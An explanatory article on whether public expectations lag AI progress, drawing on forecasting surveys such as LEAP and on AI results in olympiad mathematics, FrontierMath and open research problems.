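# Where AI has advanced faster than the public expects: mathematics, software, science questions, translation and protein structure

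## What it means for public expectations to lag, and how this is measured

Public expectations of artificial intelligence (AI) are what people outside the field believe AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some later date. People who work with the newest systems often say that these expectations lag behind the technology in olympiad and research mathematics, software engineering, graduate-level science questions, translation, and protein structure prediction. Testing this claim requires measuring both what an AI system can do and what the public expects it to do, on the same task and at the same date. Researchers routinely measure AI systems, but measurements of what the public expects on specific tasks are rare, and most opinion polls on AI cover other topics.

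### Terms

*Lay expectations* are those of people who work neither in AI nor in the field concerned. A nurse's guess at how well AI translates a contract is a lay expectation, and so is a professional translator's guess at how well it does geometry. The *lag* is how far such a guess falls below measured performance. If the nurse thinks a system answers 50% of a set of questions correctly and it answers 80%, the lag is 30 percentage points. If it answers only 40%, the nurse has overestimated it and there is no lag.

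Most measurements of performance come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare AI systems with one another and with people. FrontierMath, for example, consists of mathematics problems like those a doctoral student might spend several days on, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) puts that point at 90% for FrontierMath. The real maximum can be below 100% because test questions contain mistakes. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, cites an error rate of 5 to 10% for one benchmark.

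A score can also be misleadingly high. One cause is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on last year's competition solutions may do well on that competition but badly on new problems of the same kind. Test makers guard against this by writing new questions or keeping the old ones secret.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was a frontier model at the end of 2025 but no longer is. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, is an early example. On a hard mathematics problem, it generates many intermediate steps before answering, whereas older chatbots answered straight away.

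### Three ways to be behind

Some people may not have heard of a result. To find out, a pollster has to name it, for example by asking whether respondents knew that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. A careful pollster also includes an invented result, since some respondents will claim to have heard of anything. General questions about AI are a poor substitute. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026, 19% of US adults felt they knew hardly anything about AI and another 34% felt they knew just some, but these figures don't show what people had heard about mathematics or proteins. People can also use AI without noticing. Murphy and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than half of Americans reported using AI products, while 99% used AI-enabled tools such as navigation apps and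 streaming services every week.

Others have heard plenty about AI and still misjudge what it can do today. Showing this requires an estimate and a measurement of the same thing, so respondents guess what share of a given set of questions the best current model gets right, and the researcher compares their guesses with the actual score. Polls about trust don't measure this misjudgment. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 76% thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. Even someone who knows that models score well on science exams could reasonably give that answer, since a system can pass an exam and still produce a false telephone number.

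People can also understand what AI can do today and still underestimate what it will do next year. To show that people forecast too little progress, a researcher needs a dated forecast, a rule, set in advance, for judging it, and an outcome. This usually means waiting until the forecast date, but if performance exceeds the forecast sooner, the researcher already knows the forecast was too low.

A person can make one of these errors without making the others. For example, a teacher who has never heard of FrontierMath might guess today's best score about right. An engineer who knows the exact score might still wrongly expect it to stop rising.

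### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Much of the usable evidence on public forecasts comes from one project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, started it in June 2025 and sends participants five or six questions roughly every month. Murphy and colleagues describe the first three rounds, or waves, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The participants also included 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public. Each question has detailed rules for how it will be settled, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy, so participants have a reason to report what they really believe.

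For an event that either happens or does not, participants give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give three quantiles, the 25th, 50th (median) and 75th percentiles. The participant sees a one-in-four chance that the outcome will be below the 25th percentile, an even chance that it will be below the median, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above the 75th percentile. For example, a participant might answer 9%, 18% and 28% for the share of US working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. That participant thinks the share is as likely to be above 18% as below it, and that there is an even chance it will be between 9% and 28%.

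Reports on LEAP also use "median" in another sense. "The median expert predicts 18%" means that the researchers ranked all the experts' midpoints and took the middle one. Forecasters like this figure because a few extreme answers barely change it. The table gives some of the results from 2025. The first four rows are these medians, and the last row is an average probability.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
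|---|---|---|
| US working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| The same share, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that by 2040 AI has at least the impact of electricity or cars | 63% | 43% |

Murphy and colleagues then compared the experts with the public on all 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, and the two groups were statistically indistinguishable in 9% (the total is 101% because of rounding).

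The tally of 68 forecasts can count one topic many times, because it draws on only 14 questions, many of which participants answered for several dates and quantiles. The drug question alone supplies nine comparisons. The public expected more than the experts in four of these, all for the nearer dates, and those four make up more than a quarter of all the cases where the public expected more. The two groups' forecasts also overlap a great deal. In randomly chosen pairs of one expert and one member of the public, the expert predicts faster progress about 58% of the time on average, leaving ties aside.

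To represent the public, the institute invited about 2,600 people on an online platform for paid research volunteers. They had been highly engaged participants in its earlier projects, some of which ran for weeks. The institute later recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with no education beyond high school. The researchers gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups so that the sample matched the US population in age, gender, race and ethnicity, household income, education and party. They applied those weights to the group medians, but not to the statistical tests behind the 71% figure.

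Weighting cannot correct for traits it leaves out, such as willingness to spend half an hour forecasting AI for $8. These participants may follow AI news more closely than the typical American. If so, the typical American's forecasts would probably be even lower, though this is a guess. To check whether carelessness could explain the result, Murphy and colleagues split the public sample by accuracy in other studies. They found that neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

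LEAP provides background information with each question, along with past values where they exist, so even a participant who has never heard of a benchmark learns its current score before making a forecast. The answers therefore show how far people expect AI to advance from a known starting point, but they provide little evidence about whether people knew that starting point beforehand.

Asking people the same question twice shows whether their expectations have changed. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked again about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 stands for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the change over nine months among people who answered both times. The public's average started lowest and rose least, from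 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### The disputed scenario question

The original paper misreported the answers to one question from the first wave. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of LEAP panel members would choose each one as the best match at that time. The paper reported these estimates as the probability of each scenario, which is a different quantity, as the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. Suppose a participant gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 49 of 57 panel members to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 to choose it even if it does not. The participant's best answer to the question as worded is then more than a third. Many participants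 probably gave their own probability instead, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

The institute corrected the wording of its paper but defended the question, arguing that it can score forecasts of the panel's verdict. It also said the paper's main findings stood. Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objected that even the "slow" scenario, which includes household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher, is ambitious enough to influence every answer that follows.

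This is one of the questions on which laypeople appeared to expect faster progress than experts did, giving "rapid" an average of 26% against the experts' 23%. That reversal deserves little weight because we can't be sure how either group understood the question, and dropping it would hardly change the overall tally. The benchmark questions don't have this problem, because respondents forecast a score and the institute checks it against the published one.

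### "Too fast" is a different complaint

In opinion polls, most US adults say AI is developing too quickly, which may seem at first to conflict with the idea that public expectations lag behind AI progress. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in late September 2026. In it, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported similar results in February, with 63% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly.

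People can think AI is moving too fast and still underestimate it, because "too fast" is a judgment about what pace would be good, while a lag in expectations is a mistake about how far AI has advanced. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, in a story that Fortune ran as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Someone with that worry could have any view, or none, of how well AI does on a chemistry exam, and could overestimate its driving while underestimating its laboratory work.

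The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about expectations directly. In March 2026, 51% of adults said AI was moving faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast. This is decent evidence that when AI's pace has surprised people, it has mostly been by being faster than they expected. But the answers depend on people's memory of what they used to expect, and someone who never had an expectation can easily answer "faster". The question also covers AI in general, not any particular field.

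### When a forecast counts as too low

A public forecast lower than the expert forecast is not necessarily wrong, because the experts may be wrong. Their forecasts have changed considerably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date by which surveyed AI researchers expected human-level AI was 2061 in a 2018 publication and 2047 in a 2023 survey. It lists framing, selection and anchoring among the known weaknesses of such surveys.

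Experts have often underestimated how well AI would score on benchmarks. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* records that GPT-5.2 scored 33%, solving five of 15 problems, soon after the survey closed. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. But Epoch AI describes a benchmark on which forecasts for 2025 were too high.

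A gap between public and expert forecasts does not by itself show that the public is behind. Laypeople expected 12% of ride-hailing trips in 2030 to be driverless and experts expected 20%, but the median superforecaster, from a group chosen for accuracy, expected 8%. We won't know which group was behind until 2030.

A lag in forecasts can be established only by comparing a public forecast with an outcome, which is possible in two of the six fields. In research mathematics, respondents in LEAP's public sample forecast both AI's scores on FrontierMath and the odds of AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions. In software engineering, they forecast how long a task AI would be able to finish by the end of 2026, and a relevant measurement appeared while Forecasting Research Institute staff were still collecting answers. Olympiad mathematics, graduate-level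 science questions, translation and protein structure prediction have no comparable public forecast, so any claim of a lag there has to rest on indirect evidence.

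## Olympiad mathematics: from silver in 2024 to full marks in 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students under 20 from around the world. It is a good test of AI because the problems are new each July, so a model trained earlier can't have seen them, and because hundreds of students take the same exam. In 2024 the best AI system finished one point short of a gold medal after days of computing. In 2026 several systems got full marks, and anyone could use some of them for a few dollars.

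### The contest

Contestants sit two exams of four and a half hours on consecutive days, with three problems in each. They write proofs, and each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Graders give part marks for real progress. In the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), for example, one silver medallist has 7, 0, 4, 7, 7 and 1, or 26 points. The score needed for gold changes with the difficulty of the paper, and was 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. In 2025, 67 of 630 contestants reached it, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*.

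Olympiad problems require proofs, not just the hard sums that computers have done well for decades. The first problem of 2026 is an example (IMO, 2026). A blackboard holds 2026 whole numbers, all greater than 1 and possibly with repeats. Confucius picks two numbers greater than 1, *m* and *n*, and replaces them with gcd(*m*, *n*) and lcm(*m*, *n*)/gcd(*m*, *n*). The gcd, or greatest common divisor, is the largest number that divides both, and the lcm, or least common multiple, is the smallest number that both divide. He repeats this as long as at least two numbers on the board are greater than 1. Contestants must prove (a) that he always ends up with exactly one number greater than 1, and (b) that this last number, *M*, is the same whatever choices he makes.

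If the board starts with only 12 and 18, their gcd is 6 and their lcm is 36. Since 36/6 = 6, the first move leaves 6 and 6. The gcd and lcm of 6 and 6 are both 6, and 6/6 = 1, so the next move leaves 6 and 1. Confucius then has to stop, and *M* = 6.

With two numbers he has no choice of moves, but adding a 4 gives him one. If he starts with 12 and 18, he reaches 6, 1 and 4 as before. Then 6 and 4 become 2 and 6, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 6. If he starts with 12 and 4 instead, they become 4 and 3, then 1 and 12, and the 12 combines with the 18 to give 6 again. A computer could check a billion boards this way without proving the general result, because there are infinitely many boards.

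In *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, Evan Chen (2026) proves part (a) using the product of all the numbers on the board. Each move replaces *m* and *n* with two numbers whose product is lcm(*m*, *n*). If *m* and *n* have a common factor above 1, lcm(*m*, *n*) is smaller than *m* × *n*, so the product of the board falls. Otherwise the product stays the same, but one of the new numbers is a 1, which never changes again because moves only use numbers above 1. A product of positive whole numbers can't fall forever, and a board with 2026 places can't keep gaining 1s, so the moves must end. At least one number above 1 always remains, because the two new numbers multiply to lcm(*m*, *n*), which is greater than 1.

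Part (b) needs an *invariant*, a quantity that no move changes. We can find one by factoring each number into primes and following one prime at a time. If a prime *p* occurs *x* times in *m* and *y* times in *n*, with *x* no larger than *y*, then it occurs *x* times in the gcd, *y* times in the lcm, and *y* − *x* times in lcm/gcd. A move therefore turns the pair of exponents (*x*, *y*) into (*x*, *y* − *x*). Any number that divides *x* and *y* also divides *y* − *x*, and any number that divides *x* and *y* − *x* also divides *y*, so the two pairs have the same greatest common divisor. The greatest common divisor of all the exponents of *p* on the board therefore never changes. At the end, every number except *M* is 1, in which *p* has exponent 0, so the exponent of *p* in *M* must equal that greatest common divisor.

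On the board with 12, 18 and 4, the exponents of 2 are 2, 1 and 2, and the exponents of 3 are 1, 2 and 0. Each list has greatest common divisor 1, so *M* = 2 × 3 = 6, the same result the moves gave. Most of the difficulty is in thinking to look at the exponents, after which the proof takes only a few lines.

This was one of the easy problems. The median score was the full 7 points, compared with 0 on the third problem. Two players share a stick of length 1. The first marks up to *n* points on it, then the second marks up to *n* more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns claiming pieces, starting with the first player. The most the first player can guarantee is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), by marking off pieces in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ. With one mark each, the first player marks the stick a third of the way along and gets at least two thirds. Evan Chen describes a tempting kind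 of strategy for the second player, which acts on the two longest pieces at every step, and gives a stick of five pieces on which every version of it fails. A proof that relied on such a strategy could read well and still be wrong, which matters when AI systems grade each other's work.

### From 28 points to 42

Google DeepMind achieved the silver-level result in 2024 with two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. They relied on *formal proof*, which means writing a proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, and on similar specialised tools for geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the programs then searched for proofs. Because software could reject every faulty attempt, the programs could practise on huge numbers of problems without a human marker. They solved four of the six problems, scoring 28 points, one short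 of gold. One solution took minutes, but others took up to three days.

In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, with complete solutions to five problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OpenAI's entry as an experimental general-purpose reasoning model. Like Google's Gemini Deep Think, it read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. The software developer Simon Willison thought this was much more impressive than the previous year's result, because a single model had done it with no translation step. Still, 35 was the lowest score that earned gold, and Dawn (2025) reported that five students had scored 42.

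AI systems first achieved perfect scores in July 2026, when the contest was held in Shanghai. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and RedNote, a Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, each announced 42 out of 42. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished and had a limited time to send their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. RedNote said the rules prohibited human help. Its model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest in a family of three, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42.

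The two perfect scores come from the companies' own announcements, but the chip maker NVIDIA describes the same official marking and had a much lower score to promote. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's system scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff.

Models already on sale did just as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model, working without tools, wrote four separate solutions to each problem. A panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance by Anthropic, and gave each 7 out of 7. The model's training data ended in May 2026, two months before the contest, so it can't have included the problems or their solutions.

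*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the coding-tool maker Cline, reports how eight models scored on the problems and what they cost to run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model that anyone can download, scored 30 for 12 cents. The median human contestant scored 16. These figures make the models look somewhat better than they were, because Cline ran each model several times, kept the best score on each problem, and left the cost of the other runs out of the price.

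| Year | System | Score | Gold cutoff | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | 29 | People translated the problems; up to three days |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | 35 | Contest time; IMO coordinators marked it |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | 35 | Contest time; former medallists marked it |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) and dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 | 29 | Time limit; official marking |
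| 2026 | Nemotron system (NVIDIA) | 30 | 29 | Contest time; official marking |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | 29 | Model on sale; Anthropic arranged the marking |

### How the systems find a proof

OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed too little about their 2025 systems for anyone else to rebuild them. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Google DeepMind said Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. The company also said it had given Deep Think a collection of good solutions to learn from and some general hints about olympiad problems.

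NVIDIA published its method in 2026, along with the models and training data. Moshkov and colleagues conclude from the 2025 systems that checking proofs and choosing the right one matter as much as producing them, though those systems may have worked differently from NVIDIA's. Their system uses three versions of one language model: the standard release, a version trained on examples of proofs and criticism of proofs, and a version trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training makes the kinds of answers that earned good marks more likely.

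For each problem, the three versions first write a total of 384 attempts, using eight different sets of instructions, including one to look for counterexamples and one to prove smaller results first. Two of the versions then each mark every attempt eight times, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal error. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 marks are 1. If none passes, it generates 192 revisions from up to 16 of the best attempts and the markers' criticisms of them. This can continue for up to eight rounds. All three versions then score the surviving proofs from 0 to 7, as an IMO grader would, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

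The system finished the four proofs that earned full marks within 76 minutes. Problems 3 and 6 earned one point each, and more computing before the deadline didn't help. The run used about 4,800 hours of processor time, spread over many chips. Even with the same four and a half hours, a student can't try 384 approaches at once, as this system can. Claude Opus 5 produced 24 correct solutions out of 24 without such a system around it, which makes its result more striking.

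NVIDIA's run also exposed a weakness in automatic marking. The system's own markers and a separate panel of AI models that NVIDIA consulted afterwards both put its total at about 32, but the official graders gave it 30. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of AI markers gave credit for proofs that the human graders thought worth a single point. AI markers can agree and still be wrong, so scores given only by AI models deserve some caution, especially on the hardest problems.

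That caution applies to Cline's figures, although its markers, unlike NVIDIA's, had reference solutions to compare against. It applies less to Anthropic's, since people confirmed a full set of six proofs. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), from the makers of a system that runs other companies' models on long tasks, also found that Claude Fable 5 completed the contest. AI models audited the proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Weaker models failed on the stick problem in all 18 of their runs.

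### The dispute over the 2025 results

OpenAI tested its model on the 2025 problems independently, without entering the contest. It had former medallists mark the proofs and announced the score before Google DeepMind did. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said his company had waited because the IMO's board had asked all AI laboratories to hold their results until experts had verified them and the students had been recognised. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had spoken to someone at the IMO before publishing and had waited until the closing ceremony ended, as that person asked.

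Some people at the contest thought neither company's marking was properly official. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops at the closing party and asking coordinators, the people who settle students' marks, to assess AI solutions on the spot. Coordinators normally work from a confidential marking scheme, hear from team leaders and consult one another so that every student faces the same standard. No formal rules covered AI entries. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". However, Google quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming its 35 points and calling the solutions clear and precise.

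These complaints cast more doubt on whether the results were official than on the scores. Both companies claimed five complete proofs and nothing for the sixth problem, so neither total depended on generous part marks, and OpenAI published its proofs online. But the cutoff for gold that year was exactly 35 points, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver, and the normal marking process exists to settle such points. The 2026 arrangements largely resolved the objection for companies that entered officially. Results for models on sale, including the perfect scores, still come from tests that companies or outside testers arranged themselves.

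Another objection in 2025 was that nobody outside the companies could use the winning models, and that the models people could use did badly. Tomorrow's World Today (2025) reported that none of three public models from Google, xAI and OpenAI scored above 13 points on the same problems, when a bronze medal required 19. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, found that public models scored below 40% on those problems, although the best of them beat the top 1% of human participants across the competitions it covered. Many of those competitions ask only for a final answer, and a model can often find the right answer without being able to prove it.

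A sceptic who typed an IMO problem into a chatbot in July 2025 would therefore probably have got a bad proof, and could reasonably have doubted the announcements. But Moshkov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and Yang that reached gold level with public models by making them check and revise their proofs repeatedly. A year later the models no longer needed this procedure, so that reason for doubt no longer holds. The venture capitalist Deedy Das reported on LinkedIn that four current models had each scored 42 in his own test. One of them, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored only 35 in Cline's test, so individual scores still vary with the set-up and the marker.

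Some close observers accepted the 2025 scores but were unimpressed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that Deep Think had already shown similar ability in May, on problems from the US national olympiad. No model did well at first when that contest took place in March, but the post's author had judged even then that public models needed only small improvements to succeed. On this view, the gold medal confirmed an ability that close observers already knew about.

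Olympiad success may be weak evidence of ability in mathematical research. Contest setters choose problems they know a very good student can solve in an afternoon, whereas researchers often don't know whether a statement is true or whether anyone has the tools to prove it. The IMO paper contains no problems of that second kind, so full marks in 2026 can't resolve the doubt. They do show that the IMO is close to saturation as a test. Evidence about research has to come from open problems and from harder tests such as FrontierMath.

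### What people had expected

The best record of earlier expectations comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts predicted developments in AI, climate and other fields. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a gold-level AI result by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, while experts gave it 8.6%. One miss on its own proves little, but both groups also underestimated progress on the tournament's three other AI benchmarks. Across all four, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

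As results came in, people who followed the subject went from considering an AI gold medal very unlikely to giving it roughly even odds. In early 2025, the median forecast for gold by an open-source system was April 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). NVIDIA's open system passed the gold cutoff three months later than that, in July 2026. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders at one point gave gold by the end of 2025 a 45% chance. Comments there show that the price had jumped after DeepMind's silver in 2024.

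Nobody seems to have published a forecast of this milestone by ordinary members of the public. Metaculus users and prediction-market traders are hobbyists, so their forecasts don't represent the public's. The 2022 tournament included a comparison sample of educated laypeople, who were much less accurate overall than the other participants. However, the institute's summary gives IMO probabilities only for superforecasters and experts, so it is unclear whether the laypeople expected an AI gold medal sooner or later than the experts did. If they thought one by 2025 was almost impossible, they made the same mistake as the superforecasters.

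## Research mathematics: a public forecast overtaken within a year

The public's expectations were recorded for research mathematics, unlike for the olympiad. In mid-2025, the median forecast in LEAP's public sample was that AI's best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 50% at the end of 2030. A model reached that score by March 2026. The experts in the survey forecast higher scores, but AI progressed faster than many of them expected too. In the same year, AI systems began to solve famous open problems, which hardly anyone had expected so soon.

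### How FrontierMath works

Mathematicians wrote the problems for Epoch AI, which has published only twelve of them, so a model can't look up the answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Murphy and colleagues report that the main set had three tiers when they ran their survey. Tier 1, a quarter of the problems, was close to olympiad or very good undergraduate level. Tier 2, half of the problems, needed serious graduate training, and Tier 3 needed a specialist. Epoch AI then added Tier 4, a small set of problems that could occupy an expert for weeks or months.

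A model taking FrontierMath only has to give an answer, often a whole number or a formula, whereas an olympiad contestant has to write a proof. The model can reason and run calculations using up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). It then submits its answer as a short piece of code, and a grading program awards 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The problem writers aim to give anyone who skips the mathematics less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer.

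Epoch AI also tested people in a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 40 strong undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams, which had internet access and four and a half hours for 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. The best AI score when LEAP asked its question was also 19%. That comparison favors the AI, because the teams had only about 12 minutes per problem.

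### The forecasts and the scores

LEAP told participants about the 19% and asked for the highest score any model would achieve on Tiers 1–3 by three dates. The table shows each group's median answer for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

| By the end of | Public: 25th, 50th, 75th | Experts: 25th, 50th, 75th |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20%, 27%, 35% | 23%, 31%, 41% |
| 2027 | 28%, 38%, 50% | 38%, 55%, 70% |
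| 2030 | 36%, 50%, 65% | 52%, 75%, 93% |

Only 6% of the public gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, compared with 23% of experts. Superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'.

By August 2025, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 had scored 29%, above the public's median forecast for the end of that year. AI Beat's *When an AI Writes the Math Paper* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in March 2026, matching the public's median forecast for 2030 almost five years early. The median member of the public had given only a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by the end of 2027. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, above the experts' median forecast for 2030. The forecasts are for the highest score by each date, so a lower score later can't change these comparisons.

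Scores on Tier 4 rose even faster. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which tested several models with large computing budgets, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in a standard run. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on the tier as 98%. The score can still be below 100% because a model doesn't solve the same problems in every run.

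In their written reasons, some experts with low forecasts said they thought the fastest progress was over, or that AI companies would run short of good mathematical training data. One mathematician doubted that language models could ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that they only reproduce patterns in language. Experts with high forecasts tended to look at older benchmarks such as MATH, where scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. Progress on earlier tests turned out to be a better guide than theories of what language models can do.

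### Errors in the benchmark

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 and removed five, and of the 50 in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven. Such errors tend to lower scores, because a model that solves a problem gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong. Some of the rise in scores between March and June may therefore come from better marking rather than better models.

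If all 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 had wrong stored answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on the old version. The real maximum was probably higher, since some errors may not have affected the answer. But the experts' median forecast of 75% may have been impossible to achieve on the test they were forecasting, and so may the 90% that so few of the public expected. The errors could also affect the official result, because under LEAP's rules, if the problems change, the Forecasting Research Institute will try to have models tested on the April 2025 version.

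The 50% from March is therefore the safest comparison, because it came before the corrections. It shows that the public's median forecast was too pessimistic about timing, and the errors in the test can only have made 50% harder to reach. The 87% is strong evidence of what models can do, but weaker evidence that the experts' forecast for the original test was too low.

Another reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in use when GPT-5 Pro took the test. But access doesn't seem to explain GPT-5 Pro's result, because five of the eight different problems it solved over two runs were among the 20 that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI. It can't explain Claude Fable 5's scores either, because Anthropic doesn't have the same access.

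### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made at that time by 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. The median expert put it at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was also about 20%, and the public's answers were much the same as the experts' at every date.

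The low numbers for 2027 and 2030 partly reflect the rules. LEAP will count a solution only once the Clay Institute recognises it, which requires general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. The whole process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 only 2% because of the two-year wait. He put 2030 at 40%, mainly because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within 18 months.

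A solution announced in September 2026 can't count before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no". People who gave that date a low probability will therefore score well on accuracy. We can't tell how many of the public noticed the two-year rule, so the prize question is much weaker evidence of a lag than FrontierMath.

Still, many of the experts doubted AI's ability as well as the paperwork. One mathematician wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but did not seem able to do creative mathematics at all. Another expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about these problems. Among members of the public whose accuracy in other studies the researchers could check, the less accurate tended to expect faster progress on the prize problems, though the link was weak.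 People whose caution had served them well on other subjects may have been too cautious here.

### Open problems solved in 2026

There were good reasons to doubt AI's ability to do research mathematics in 2025. That October, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had actually found solutions that people had already published. By the following summer, AI was producing new results. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture concerns when polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another can be reversed by other polynomial formulas. Alpöge and the model found a counterexample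 that others can check by calculation. At the start of August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, each with a computer-checkable proof in Lean.

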